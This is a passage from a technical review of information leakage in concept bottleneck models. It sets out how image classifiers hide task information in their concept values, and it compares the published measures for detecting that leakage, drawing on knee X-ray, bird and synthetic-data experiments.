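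The hidden code also interferes with interventions. When the feature is present and $y$ is 0, the encoder outputs 0.7. If a person sees that the feature is clearly present and raises the value to 0.9, the concept becomes more accurate, but the predictor's answer changes from the correct 0 to 1.

Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models*, created nearly this situation with four clusters of points in a plane, one for each combination of concept and task label. Their encoder learned only to tell the two concept values apart. A predictor given the encoder's soft outputs got the task label right 85.6% of the time, compared with 49.5% for one given the rounded outputs. The soft outputs carried information about the task label because they depended on a point's distance from the line separating the concept values, and the clusters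 for the two task labels lay at different distances from that line.

### Defining the two kinds of leakage

A concept is supposed to carry some information about the task, since a "bone spur" variable unrelated to arthritis would be useless. Definitions of leakage therefore compare the predicted concept with the true one. For Espinosa Zarlenga, task leakage occurs when a predicted concept $\hat C_i$ has more mutual information with the task label than the true concept $C_i$ has:

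$$I(\hat C_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y).$$

In the coin-flip example, the left side is 1 bit and the right side is 0.

Inter-concept leakage is the same kind of excess, but about another concept $C_j$:

$$I(\hat C_i; C_j) > I(C_i; C_j), \qquad j \neq i.$$

Some overlap is legitimate here too. If worn knees tend to have both bone spurs and a narrow joint space, the true label for one is evidence about the other. Leakage is any information about the other concept that the predicted value carries beyond what the true label provides.

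*Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) defines task leakage slightly differently, as $I(Y; \hat C \mid C)$, the information that predicted concepts hold about the task label once the true concepts are known. The chain rule for mutual information connects the two versions:

$$I(\hat C;Y) - I(C;Y) = I(\hat C;Y \mid C) - I(C;Y \mid \hat C).$$

The last term is the task information that the encoder loses by misjudging concepts. If the encoder makes no mistakes, this term is zero and the definitions agree. If it makes many, the lost information can cancel the leakage. For example, a "bone spur" variable that often misses bone spurs but also encodes the patient's age might pass the first test and fail the second.

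### One concept that did the work of ten

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, looked for leakage by making the bottleneck much too small. They used the knee X-rays and ten concepts of Koh and colleagues, but trained each model with only one concept. They compared each model with a predictor that received the concept's true value. A model that uses only its concept should do about as well as that predictor.

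The table shows the error in estimating arthritis severity, so lower is better. The one-concept columns show the best and worst of the ten concepts.

| Model | Best single concept | Worst single concept | All ten concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Sequential training | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.42 |
| Independent training | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.44 |
| True concept values | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.16 |

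The jointly trained models did almost as well with one concept as with ten. For the eighth concept on the list, the true value gave an error of 0.78 and the joint model's value gave 0.45. The joint model must have encoded much of what it had learned about arthritis severity in a number labelled as one symptom.

Margeloiu and colleagues say sequential and independent training perform about as well as the true concepts. Their results are less reassuring for sequential training, which exceeded the true value on nine of the ten concepts and tied on the other. The differences were mostly a few hundredths, but the standard deviations were below 0.01.

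The coin-flip example shows why joint training encourages leakage. For a yes-or-no concept, the usual penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the encoder gives to the correct answer. An encoder that always outputs 0.9 or 0.1 pays 0.105 per picture. An encoder that uses the code pays 0.105 for half the pictures and 0.357 for the rest, an average of 0.231, so the code costs 0.126. In return, the output penalty falls from 0.693, the cost of guessing a coin flip, to almost nothing. With the weight $\lambda$ on concept errors, the code lowers the total penalty whenever

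$$0.126\,\lambda < 0.693,$$

or whenever $\lambda$ is below about 5.5. Margeloiu and colleagues used a $\lambda$ of 1 for the knees and 0.01 for the bird photographs.

If the encoder uses a subtler code, outputting 0.90 and 0.89 instead of 0.9 and 0.7, the added concept loss drops to about 0.006, and $\lambda$ would have to exceed 120 before the code stopped lowering the joint loss. The predictor would have to respond to very small differences, but nothing in the joint loss prevents it from learning to.

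### Where in the picture a concept comes from

Margeloiu and colleagues also used saliency maps, which are importance maps like those for the Pong agents, to check which parts of the bird photographs the concepts depended on. The map for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and none of three saliency methods highlighted the leg for "leg color".

Leakage from joint training can't fully explain the maps, because the independently trained encoder gave similar ones and had never seen a species label. The concept labels probably contributed. In this version of the dataset, every training photograph of a species has the same concept labels, so an encoder can learn a species' wing pattern by recognising its general appearance. The resulting "wing pattern" value would contain information about the rest of the bird.

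Saliency maps are weak evidence by themselves, and Margeloiu and colleagues suspect that existing saliency methods may be poorly suited to concept bottlenecks. However, *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) also found maps that missed the expected part of the bird. For a photograph of a Le Conte's sparrow, one model's maps for brown upper parts, a striped breast and a short bill were similar. There is similar evidence from a test that doesn't rely on saliency maps. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) describes a study that masked the part of an image containing a concept and found that bottleneck models still predicted a value for it.

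Bad labels can also change what a variable means, especially when another model supplies them. In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) studied concepts learned on top of a frozen image network. In one experiment, the object detector Grounding DINO supplied the concept labels for synthetic pictures of coloured shapes. The finished classifier was 100% accurate. When they replaced its predictor with the correct rule for turning true concepts into classes, accuracy dropped to 4%, close to the 2.8% expected from guessing. The learned predictor had adapted to concepts that no longer meant what their names suggested.

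Random labelling mistakes did much less harm. With 25% random noise in the labels, concept accuracy was still 98%, because random errors tend to cancel out in training. Consistent errors, such as marking "boat" in every picture that contains water, do not cancel out. Schmalwasser and colleagues distinguish this problem from leakage, since either can occur without the other. Consistent errors in GPT-4o's labels would affect CB-RM in the same way.

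### Leakage without joint training

Margeloiu and colleagues suggested that training an encoder without the task labels would not encourage leakage. A month later, *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) showed that leakage can occur even when training doesn't encourage it.

In one experiment, researchers trained a model to classify handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset as odd or even. The only concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5", and they removed every 4 and 5 from the training and test images, so the correct answer for both concepts was always "no". They used sequential training, in which the predictor learned from the encoder's two outputs. Because the concepts contained no information about the task, the predictor should have been right about 50% of the time, but it was right 69% of the time.

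The encoder's outputs still varied across images, even though every label was the same. Mahinpei and colleagues found that the variation roughly followed the first principal component of the images, the direction in which they differ most. This component had a correlation of −0.72 with the "4" output and −0.67 with the "5" output. It predicts whether a digit is odd or even with 86% accuracy, so a variable that follows it loosely can still be useful for the task.

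Lockhart and colleagues repeated the test with 3 and 4 as the missing digits and got 67.3% accuracy from the soft outputs and 50.5% from the rounded ones. They also ran it with all the digits present. A model that can only recognise 3s and 4s knows the answer for a fifth of the images and has to guess the rest, so without leakage it should score about 60%. The rounded outputs scored 59.6% and the soft outputs 64.2%, so leakage was smaller but still present when the concepts occurred in the data.

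In another experiment, Mahinpei and colleagues made a dataset with two features and three mutually exclusive concepts, and again used sequential training. The table gives the predictor's accuracy with different inputs on a yes-or-no task.

| What the predictor received | Task accuracy |
|---|---|
| True concept labels | 74.5% |
| Encoder outputs, limited to between 0 and 1 | 89.5% |
| Encoder outputs, unlimited | 95.9% |
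| The two original features | 99.3% |

The encoder with unlimited outputs identified the right concept 87.0% of the time, yet its predictions were far more useful than the true labels because it had mostly copied the two features, with some distortion. Someone who saw only the last two rows might wrongly conclude that the concepts explain the task almost completely, with a loss of 3.4 points of accuracy. The amount of leakage also depended on the range of the encoder's output, a technical choice that has nothing to do with the concepts.

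### Why soft values have room to spare

Rounding 0.9 and 0.7 to 1 discards the difference between them, which a real-valued concept can carry. With many concepts, this extra information adds up. Mahinpei and colleagues demonstrated this with meaningless concepts. They kept only the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7, drew random flat boundaries through the space of possible images, and defined each concept as being on one side of a boundary. The task was still to classify digits as odd or even. They averaged the accuracies over ten runs.

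| Number of random concepts | Hard values | Soft values |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 2 | 65.3% | 71.6% |
| 5 | 72.2% | 80.6% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 50 | 78.2% | 89.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

A model that saw all 784 pixels scored 99%. The soft random concepts moved towards that figure as their number grew.

Schmalwasser and colleagues explain how meaningless concepts can carry so much. They replaced the concept layer of an image classifier with random numbers and compared it with layers of the same size built from named concepts. On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, the named concepts did only marginally better. Their explanation starts from the observation that a network's internal activity $a$ usually varies in far fewer ways than its length suggests. Suppose it varies in only $m$ independent ways, so that $a = Uz$, where $z$ is a list of $m$ numbers and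 $U$ is a fixed matrix. A layer of $K$ random concepts computes

$$\hat c = \sigma(Pa) = \sigma(PUz),$$

where $P$ is a random matrix and $\sigma$ here is any squashing function that can be reversed. If $K$ is at least $m$, a predictor can undo each step:

$$a = U\,(PU)^{\dagger}\,\sigma^{-1}(\hat c),$$

where $\dagger$ marks a generalised inverse of the matrix. The predictor then has the original activity back and can do whatever the ordinary network did with it. In practice the activity only roughly fits this description, and a trained predictor may not find the exact inverse. But the argument explains why a high task score is poor evidence that the concepts mean anything. It also depends on $\sigma$ being reversible, which rounding is not.

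Random concepts are an extreme case. When a soft concept is trained on good labels, most of its variation has to follow the label, so much less of it can carry other information. The remaining variation can still be enough for the task, as the odd-or-even test showed.

### Incomplete concept sets, and two repairs that failed

Spare room matters more when the named concepts leave out something the task needs. In the coin-flip example, the code was worth 0.693 only because the concept could not predict $y$. If the concept set had been complete, the code would not have helped the predictor.

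Mahinpei and colleagues tested this with three independent quantities, $x$, $y$ and $z$, each equally likely to be positive or negative. (Here $x$ and $y$ are not the input and output.) The task was to predict whether at least two were positive, so the three concepts "is $x$ positive", "is $y$ positive" and "is $z$ positive" form a complete set. They used joint training for two models, one with all three concepts and one without the concept for $z$.

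They scored the models by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The true signs of $x$ and $y$ alone give an AUC of 0.875 and an accuracy of 75%. The model without a concept for $z$ reached 0.999. (Mahinpei and colleagues put the best possible accuracy from two signs at about 83%, which looks like a slip. The two signs agree half the time and settle the answer. Otherwise the sign of $z$ decides, and the model has to guess, which gives 75%.)

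The two named variables carried the missing information. Each predicted the sign of $z$ with an AUC of about 0.75, although $z$ was independent of both $x$ and $y$. Leakage was weaker but still present in the model with all three concepts, where each variable predicted the signs of the other two quantities with an AUC of 0.63 to 0.67.

Mahinpei and colleagues added a third, unnamed variable to the model that lacked a concept for $z$, hoping it would learn the sign of $z$ and keep that information out of the named ones. It did not do so reliably. Its AUC for the sign of $z$ averaged 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.4, so the result varied widely from run to run, and the two named variables still predicted the sign with AUCs of 0.68 and 0.69. Neither of the two penalties in joint training depends on which variable carries the extra information.

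Mahinpei and colleagues also tested concept whitening, a 2020 method that decorrelates and normalizes a network's internal channels, then rotates them so that chosen channels line up with chosen concepts. The task was to say whether a digit from 1 to 6 was less than 4. The relevant concepts were "is a 1", "is a 2" and "is a 3", and the researchers aligned channels with only the first two. The result passed the method's own purity checks, but a small network trained on any single channel could predict any of the three concepts with more than 95% accuracy.

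One reason they give is that the purity checks reduce each channel, which is a whole grid of numbers, to a single number and miss whatever else the grid contains. The other is that removing correlation doesn't make variables independent. In the coin-flip example, the encoder's output averages 0.5 whether $y$ is 1 or 0, so its correlation with $y$ is exactly zero even though the output determines $y$.

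The leakage made the predictor's weights misleading as well. "Is a 1" and "is a 2" matter equally for the task, but the final layer gave the first a weight of 0.874 and the second 0.056. A person reading those weights would wrongly conclude that the model's prediction hardly depended on whether the digit was a 2.

### Whether hard concepts can leak

Lockhart and colleagues write that rounding soft concept values eliminates leakage. Their results support this on four datasets whose concept labels contained no information about the task, where the rounded outputs scored between 47% and 51%. But each test had only one or two concepts, which left little room for a combination of values to carry extra information.

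A larger set of concepts can carry more information beyond its labels. Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models*, argue that a predictor can use irrelevant hard concepts to learn about the class, a finding they credit to Mahinpei and colleagues. For example, eight yes-or-no values have 256 combinations, enough to give each of the 200 bird species its own. If eight of a bird classifier's concepts have nothing to do with species, and their labels are vague or errors on them are only lightly penalized, the encoder could use them together as a code for the species, and each value would still look like an ordinary answer to a question about the bird.

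Mistakes on relevant concepts could also carry extra information. The bird encoders of Koh and colleagues got about 97% of 112 attributes right, and so made roughly three mistakes per photograph. There are about 228,000 ways to choose three attributes out of 112, so which ones an encoder gets wrong could in principle convey almost 18 bits. Identifying one of 200 species takes fewer than 8. The 18 bits are an upper limit, and real mistakes are probably much less organised.

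There is less direct evidence for leakage through hard concepts than through soft ones. Mahinpei and colleagues' 100 random hard concepts predicted whether a digit was odd or even with 78.3% accuracy, well above chance. But if those hard values matched their labels, this would not be task leakage by Espinosa Zarlenga's definition, because each variable would carry exactly the information in its label. Together, though, 100 arbitrary labels describe much of the picture, and if they had plausible names, the predictor's output would seem to be based on 100 meaningful facts.

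Sun and colleagues removed each model's most important concepts and measured how fast its accuracy fell, reasoning that a model without leakage should collapse quickly. A model with random concepts still scored about 20% on CIFAR-100 and about 90% on a set of flower photographs after losing its top 10% of concepts. This suggests that the model had spread its information widely, but they did not test for a code, so the result doesn't show how a hard bottleneck would encode a class.

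Part of the disagreement is about definitions. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines leakage as the information soft concepts give about the task beyond that given by hard concepts. By that definition, a model that passes on only hard values cannot leak.

Sinha and Zhang misreport Mahinpei and colleagues as finding significantly more leakage with hard concepts than with soft ones. In Mahinpei and colleagues' table of random concepts, soft values gave better predictions for every number of concepts tested, by 3.4 points with one concept and by 14.1 points with 100. Soft values also beat hard ones on all six of Lockhart and colleagues' datasets. Mahinpei and colleagues actually wrote that even hard concepts can capture more than one might expect, so leakage may remain a problem whatever the format.

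### Predicting a concept does not confine a variable to it

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* traces all these results to one gap in the training objective. A concept bottleneck model trains each variable $z_j$ to predict its concept $c_j$, which amounts to maximising the mutual information $I(Z_j; C_j)$. A variable that does this fully is *sufficient* for the concept, meaning that it contains everything the input reveals about it. But nothing in the objective makes the variable *minimal*, or free of everything else. That would require

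$$I(Z_j; X \mid C_j) = 0,$$

so that once the concept is known, the variable has nothing more to tell about the input. In the worst case, $z_j$ could encode the whole input and still predict its concept perfectly. A thermometer reading with the patient's name in the last decimal places would still be an accurate temperature.

The paper measures this extra information by leaving some image properties out of the concept set, some useful for the task and others irrelevant to it. The table shows how much the models' variables reduced uncertainty about the missing properties, beyond what the true concepts already explained. MPI3D and Shapes3D contain images of simple scenes, and the other datasets contain photographs.

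| Model and missing properties | MPI3D | Shapes3D | CIFAR-10 | Birds | Animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, useful for the task | 35.0% | 45.5% | 19.8% | 3.8% | 1.5% |
| Bottleneck model, useful for the task | 28.1% | 18.1% | 18.5% | 3.8% | 1.4% |
| Ordinary network, irrelevant to the task | 11.3% | 42.7% | – | – | – |
| Bottleneck model, irrelevant to the task | 7.4% | 20.6% | – | – | – |

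On MPI3D and Shapes3D, the bottleneck models predicted every concept correctly, so concept accuracy did not reveal the extra information in their concept variables. They also scored 99.9% and 100% on the task, while two variants that apply a bottleneck after these variables scored only about 24% and 30%. Most of the task accuracy therefore came from information outside the concepts. The models also kept information that was useless for the task, which an incentive to solve the task can't explain. Neural networks often retain details they don't need, and a penalty for wrong concepts does not discourage this.

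On the bird and animal photographs, both the bottleneck models and the ordinary networks retained very little information about the missing properties. The measure depends on how well a small classifier can extract a property, so a value may be low partly because the property was hard to extract.

The argument is strongest when the variable feeds a separate network that predicts the concept, and weaker in the common design where the variable is itself a probability. In that design, the usual concept penalty has a single best value for each image, the true probability that the concept is present given that image. An encoder that reached this value on a clear photograph would output exactly 0 or 1 and could not encode anything else in the variable. The variable can still carry extra information because real encoders stop short of the best value, and because the best value for an ambiguous image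 lies between 0 and 1 and depends on what makes the image ambiguous.

That remaining uncertainty can help with the task. In one of Lockhart and colleagues' datasets, the concept was impossible to determine for every example of one class and easy to determine for the other. Rounded concepts scored 51.9% and soft ones scored 99.7%, because uncertainty about the concept indicated the class. Lockhart and colleagues consider this use of uncertainty legitimate and want to preserve it, but it would count as leakage under the definitions based on mutual information, since a true label of 0 or 1 carries no uncertainty.

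## Measuring leakage

Papers on concept bottlenecks usually report concept accuracy and task accuracy, and neither reveals leakage. Concept accuracy rounds each value before checking it, so in the coin-flip example 0.9 and 0.7 both counted as a correct "yes". High task accuracy may come from good concepts or from information hidden in the concept values.

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, showed this using pairs of models with almost the same accuracies. They used synthetic data, so they knew the true concepts and the rule that links them to the task. They replaced every predicted concept with its true value and measured how far task accuracy fell below that of a predictor trained on true concepts. They call this shortfall the intervention score.

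| Data | Concepts passed on as | Concept accuracy | Task accuracy | Intervention score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table of numbers | probabilities, $\lambda = 5$ | 99.3% | 99.0% | 0 points |
| Table of numbers | logits, $\lambda = 5$ | 99.5% | 99.1% | 30.1 points |
| Flat shapes | logits, $\lambda = 5$ | 99.3% | 96.5% | 0 points |
| Flat shapes | logits, $\lambda = 0.5$ | 99.2% | 96.5% | 13.9 points |
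| 3D scenes | probabilities, $\lambda = 0.1$ | 100% | 100% | 0 points |
| 3D scenes | probabilities, $\lambda = 0.01$ | 100% | 100% | 67.4 points |

The last model classified every scene correctly from its own concept values but only about a third of them from the true values. Its accuracies did not reveal this difference.

### Accuracy above the ceiling

The simplest measure asks whether a model does better than its concepts should allow. Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, define leakage as

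$$\Lambda = \max\big(\text{accuracy of the model} - \text{best accuracy possible from the true concepts},\; 0\big).$$

Kalampalikis and colleagues measured leakage on FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes, shoes and bags, using eight concepts such as "tops" and "shoes". "Tops" covers T-shirts, pullovers and shirts, so even perfect concept values can't distinguish them, and the best accuracy from true concepts was 60%. A standard bottleneck model reached 91.2%, about 31 points higher. When they replaced its concept values with the true ones, its accuracy fell to the 60% level.

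Margeloiu and colleagues used the same logic when they compared their one-concept knee models with predictors that received the true concept.

The measure needs concept labels and the best possible predictor, which is rarely known. Kalampalikis and colleagues replaced that predictor with a linear classifier trained on the true concepts. If the real rule is not linear, the classifier underestimates how well the true concepts can predict the target, which makes leakage look larger than it is.

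A more serious limitation is that no model can score above the ceiling when the concept set is complete. Adding three concepts about seasons to FashionMNIST raised the ceiling to 100%, so $\Lambda$ would have been zero for any model. Concept errors can also hide leakage. In a task of detecting smiles in photographs, the ceiling was 84.5% and the bottleneck model scored 79.3%, but it got only about 80% of its concepts right. Leaked information could have made up for some of those errors without raising the model's score above the ceiling.

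### Comparing classifiers on true and predicted concepts

Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) propose the LEAK score in *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?* It can detect leakage even when the full concept set is complete. They rank the $k$ concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the task label, weakest first. For every $\ell$ from 1 to $k$, they then train two linear classifiers to predict the label from only the first $\ell$ concepts, one using true values and the other using the model's predicted values.

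The true values of the weakest concepts say little about the task. If their predicted values say much more, the extra information has probably leaked in. Debole and colleagues measure each classifier by its F1 score, which combines the share of its positive answers that are right with the share of real positives it finds, and runs from 0 to 1. The gap at each step is

$$\text{gap}_\ell = F_1^{\text{predicted}}(\ell) - F_1^{\text{true}}(\ell),$$

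and the final score averages the positive gaps and rescales them so that the maximum is 1:

$$\text{LEAK} = \frac{1}{kZ}\sum_{\ell=1}^{k}\max(\text{gap}_\ell, 0), \qquad Z = 1 - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{\ell=1}^{k}F_1^{\text{true}}(\ell).$$

Suppose there are three concepts, and the classifiers score 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9 on true values and 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 on predicted ones. The average gap is 0.13 and $Z$ is 0.33, so LEAK is 0.4. This means that using predicted values instead of true ones moves the average score 40% of the way to a perfect score.

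One test used photographs of celebrities, and the task was to predict the recorded gender from 39 other attributes. A standard bottleneck model trained on human labels scored 0.41, and "big lips" and "bald" seemed to contribute most. A model trained on labels from LLaVA, which answers questions about images, scored 0.99.

Labelling errors may explain part of the second figure. LLaVA's labels had an average precision of 69% and recall of 67%, measured against human labels. If its mistakes depended on the gender of the face, an encoder that copied its answers would carry extra information about gender. LEAK would count that as leakage, although Schmalwasser and colleagues treat consistent labelling errors as a separate problem.

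LEAK can also be too low because, as Debole and colleagues point out, a linear classifier can miss information encoded non-linearly. In the coin-flip example, the task label is 1 when the concept value is 0.9 or 0.1 and 0 when it is 0.7 or 0.3. A linear classifier has only one cut-off, so it gets at most three of the four cases right.

A low score may also mean that the concept values contain little information of any kind. One model had a LEAK of 0.01 on the bird photographs, but its F1 score for identifying the species was only 0.27.

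### Information beyond the hard value

Conditional mutual information, which the previous section introduced as a definition of task leakage, avoids the restriction to linear classifiers. With $c$ as the hard concepts and $\hat c$ as the soft ones, it is the difference between two entropies:

$$I(y;\hat c \mid c) = H(y \mid c) - H(y \mid \hat c, c).$$

In the coin-flip example, the hard concept leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about the label and the soft value removes all of it, so the leakage is 1 bit.

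*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* estimates this quantity with decision trees. The method first grows a tree on hard concepts until further splits would leave too few examples in a branch. It then tries to extend each branch using the soft values of the concepts already tested in that branch. The minimum number of examples per branch stays the same, so any new split must use information missing from the hard values.

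The leakage at a new split is its information gain, the fall in average entropy. Suppose a branch holds 100 birds, 50 from each of two species, so the entropy is 1 bit. If a cut-off on the soft value divides them into two groups of 50, each 90% one species, the average entropy falls to about 0.47 bits and the gain is about 0.53 bits.

The method shows where leakage occurs. In a test on handwritten 6s, 8s and 9s, with length, thickness and width as concepts, the hard tree had 15 branches. Soft values from an encoder trained only on concept labels extended three of them, with gains of at most 0.23 bits per split. Soft values from a jointly trained encoder extended six, with gains of up to 0.97 bits. On the branch with the largest gain, accuracy rose from 45% with hard concepts to 58% with soft values from the first encoder and 81% with those from the second. On the bird photographs, the total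 gain fell as the researchers added more concepts.

However, the extension uses soft values only for concepts already tested on the branch, and hard values for the rest. If a jointly trained encoder puts information about the species in a concept that the hard tree never used on that branch, the method misses it. Trees also choose one split at a time, so they can miss two values that are informative only in combination.

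*Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* estimates the same kind of quantity with two classifiers. One predicts the label from the true concepts, and the other predicts it from both the true and the predicted concepts. Each classifier's average log loss, $-\log p(y)$, estimates the entropy of the label given that classifier's inputs, and the difference between the two losses estimates the leakage.

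An imperfect classifier always has a higher expected penalty than the true entropy. If $D_c$ and $D_{\hat c,c}$ are the excess penalties of the two classifiers, the expected estimate is

$$I(y;\hat c\mid c) + D_c - D_{\hat c, c}.$$

A poor classifier on the true concepts makes the leakage estimate too high, and a poor classifier on the combined inputs makes it too low. The estimate can even be negative, although leakage itself can't be.

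The researchers tested the method on artificial data in which they controlled how much task information bypassed the true concepts. They varied the number of examples from 500 to 10,000 and the number of concepts from 50 to 200, and tested 30 levels of leakage for each combination. XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees, tracked the level of leakage most reliably. Random forests, which average many separately grown trees, often gave negative estimates and in some settings barely responded to changes in leakage.

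This shows that the estimate moves in the right direction but does not establish that its value in bits is accurate. In a preliminary test on jointly trained bottleneck models, again with artificial data, the estimate fell as $\lambda$ rose, as expected, since a larger $\lambda$ penalizes concept errors more heavily.

### Scores for individual concepts

Parisini and colleagues score each concept separately. Their concepts-task leakage score (CTL) for concept $i$ is the excess in Espinosa Zarlenga's definition of task leakage, divided by the entropy of the label:

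$$\text{CTL}_i = \frac{\max\{I(\hat c_i; y) - I(c_i; y),\; 0\}}{H(y)}.$$

If the label has 2 bits of entropy and the true "bone spur" value provides 0.5 bits about it while the predicted one provides 0.9, the score is $(0.9 - 0.5)/2 = 0.2$. A negative difference means the encoder has learned the concept poorly, so the formula sets the score to zero.

The interconcept leakage score (ICL) makes a similar comparison for pairs of concepts. Let $R$ be the information that two variables share, scaled by their entropies:

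$$R(u,v) = \frac{I(u;v)}{\sqrt{H(u)\,H(v)}}, \qquad \text{ICL}_{ij} = \max\{R(\hat c_i,\hat c_j) - R(c_i,c_j),\; 0\}.$$

The ICL score rises when two predicted concepts are more closely related than the corresponding true concepts. Averaging over concepts gives one CTL score and one ICL score for the whole model. Parisini and colleagues say that one model leaks more than another if both scores are clearly higher, or if one is clearly higher and the other is about the same. They draw no conclusion when one score is higher and the other is lower.

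They tested the scores on the three synthetic datasets in the table above. They also made a version of each with strongly correlated concepts, because correlation makes leakage between concepts harder to separate from legitimate overlap. Both scores ranked the pairs of models correctly and stayed close to zero for hard bottleneck models, which by their definition cannot leak.

The older Oracle Impurity Score (OIS) did worse. For every pair of concepts, it trains a small neural network to predict one concept's true value from the other's predicted value, then compares the results with those obtained from the other's true value. The scores varied so much between evaluations that OIS could not distinguish between paired models. OIS was also well above zero for hard models, and about as high as for some leaky ones. A related score, which measures information about a concept in groups of other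 concepts, was even higher for hard models and tended to fall as leakage increased.

In the main test, Parisini and colleagues trained 60 or 70 models on each dataset with different values of $\lambda$, then calculated the Pearson correlation between each leakage score and the intervention score.

| Data | CTL | ICL | OIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table of numbers | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| Flat shapes | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
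| 3D scenes | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Table of numbers, correlated concepts | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.27 |
| Flat shapes, correlated concepts | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| 3D scenes, correlated concepts | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.70 |

Of the two new scores, CTL outperformed OIS on all six datasets, while ICL was ahead on three and slightly behind on the other three. Parisini and colleagues nevertheless write that both scores systematically outperform OIS on all the datasets. They also call the CTL correlations significant throughout, although the p-value for the tabular dataset with correlated concepts was 0.059, just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

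By these scores, removing about a third of the concepts increased leakage in eight of nine comparisons, and using a linear predictor for a task that depends non-linearly on the concepts increased it in seven of nine. In the second case, the concept set is complete but the predictor can't represent the rule, so joint training stores part of the rule in the concept values. In models that passed soft concept values to the predictor, raising $\lambda$ reduced leakage but never eliminated it, and the lowest level was higher for logits than for probabilities.

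### Concept Embedding Models

Concept Embedding Models compute two vectors for each concept, one for when it is present and one for when it is absent, and predict the probability that it is present. The predictor receives the average of the two vectors, weighted by that probability. A person intervenes on a concept by choosing one of its vectors.

The training penalty for wrong concepts applies only to the probability, so the lists can encode almost any other information about the input. Parisini and colleagues tested these models, with 16 numbers in each list, on the three synthetic datasets without strongly correlated concepts. They varied $\lambda$ and how often the model saw corrected concepts during training. At every setting tried, the lists separated by task label as well as by concept. Lists that encoded only a yes-or-no concept should have formed two clusters.

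This leakage was harder to measure than leakage in single numbers, because the bias in mutual information estimates depends on the length of the list. Subtracting the estimate for one true number from the estimate for 16 predicted numbers would be misleading, so Parisini and colleagues measured the information in the lists without subtracting what the true concepts provide. Because the result includes legitimate information about the task, it is weaker evidence of task leakage than a CTL score would be. However, task accuracy rose and fell with this information and not with concept accuracy, which suggests that the models relied on more than the concepts.

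The evidence for interconcept leakage is stronger, because in these datasets the true concepts had little or no relation to one another. Increasing $\lambda$ made each list a better predictor of its own concept, but also of the others. Leakage in the concept probabilities fell, so someone who checked only those would conclude that stronger concept training had solved the problem, even though the information had moved to the lists that the predictor uses.

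### Correct and wrong interventions

Interventions test for leakage through the model's behaviour, without estimating mutual information. If a predictor relies on the concepts as named, correcting their values should improve its answers or leave them unchanged. Parisini and colleagues consider a fall in accuracy certain evidence of leakage, but a rise does not rule it out.

A drop in accuracy when true concept values replace an encoder's outputs probably doesn't prove leakage. A predictor trained on those outputs can adapt to consistent mistakes, such as "bone spur" values that are always a little low, and then do worse with true values even if nothing has leaked. With logits, a poor choice of the number that stands for "yes" can also lower accuracy.

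A correct intervention can also fail to expose leakage in a Concept Embedding Model. Choosing the "present" list leaves its contents unchanged, and the network, which computed both lists from the same input, may have stored the task label in each. Parisini and colleagues found that some severely leaky models of this kind had an intervention score of zero.

Deliberately wrong interventions reveal more about leakage. If someone sets every concept to the opposite of its true value, a bird classifier that depends on its concepts should misidentify the species. If it still identifies the species correctly, it must be using information that the intervention does not change.

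Huang, Lai and Yue (2026), in *Concept Labels Are Not Enough*, applied both tests to photographs of birds, animals and faces. They compared a standard bottleneck model, a Concept Embedding Model, and a bottleneck model trained with an added penalty that encourages the encoder's filters to form separate groups. On the birds, correct values helped the Concept Embedding Model less than the other two. When all the values were wrong, the Concept Embedding Model's accuracy fell less than the penalized model's. Results on the other two datasets were similar.

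Huang and colleagues interpret this as a sign that less information bypasses the concepts in the model with the penalty, but say it is not a direct causal measurement of leakage. Each curve comes from a single training run. A strong response to wrong values also does not rule out leakage, because overwriting a single soft value that encodes the species will mislead the predictor too.

They give another example of how the output can be right while the concepts are wrong. They covered the regions relevant to certain concepts in a photograph of a green violetear, a hummingbird. Several of those concept values went up instead of down, and two of the four shown were wrong, yet the model still named the right species. We would expect this if the concept values contained other information about the species, although the uncovered parts of the bird may also have been enough to predict the remaining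 concepts.

### Where the measures disagree

The measures can give opposite results because they compare the model with different baselines. Three small examples, each with yes-or-no concepts and a coin-flip task label, show this.

The first is the coin-flip example. In the second, one concept always equals the label, so the set is complete, but the confidence of an irrelevant concept also encodes the label. In the third, two irrelevant concepts each have high or low confidence at random, but their confidence levels match when the label is 1 and differ when it is 0.

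| Example | Accuracy surplus | LEAK | Conditional information | CTL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One concept encodes the label | 50 points | partial | 1 bit | 1 |
| Another concept already gives the label | 0 | partial | 0 | 1 for the leaky concept |
| Two concepts encode it only together | 50 points | little or none | 1 bit | 0 |

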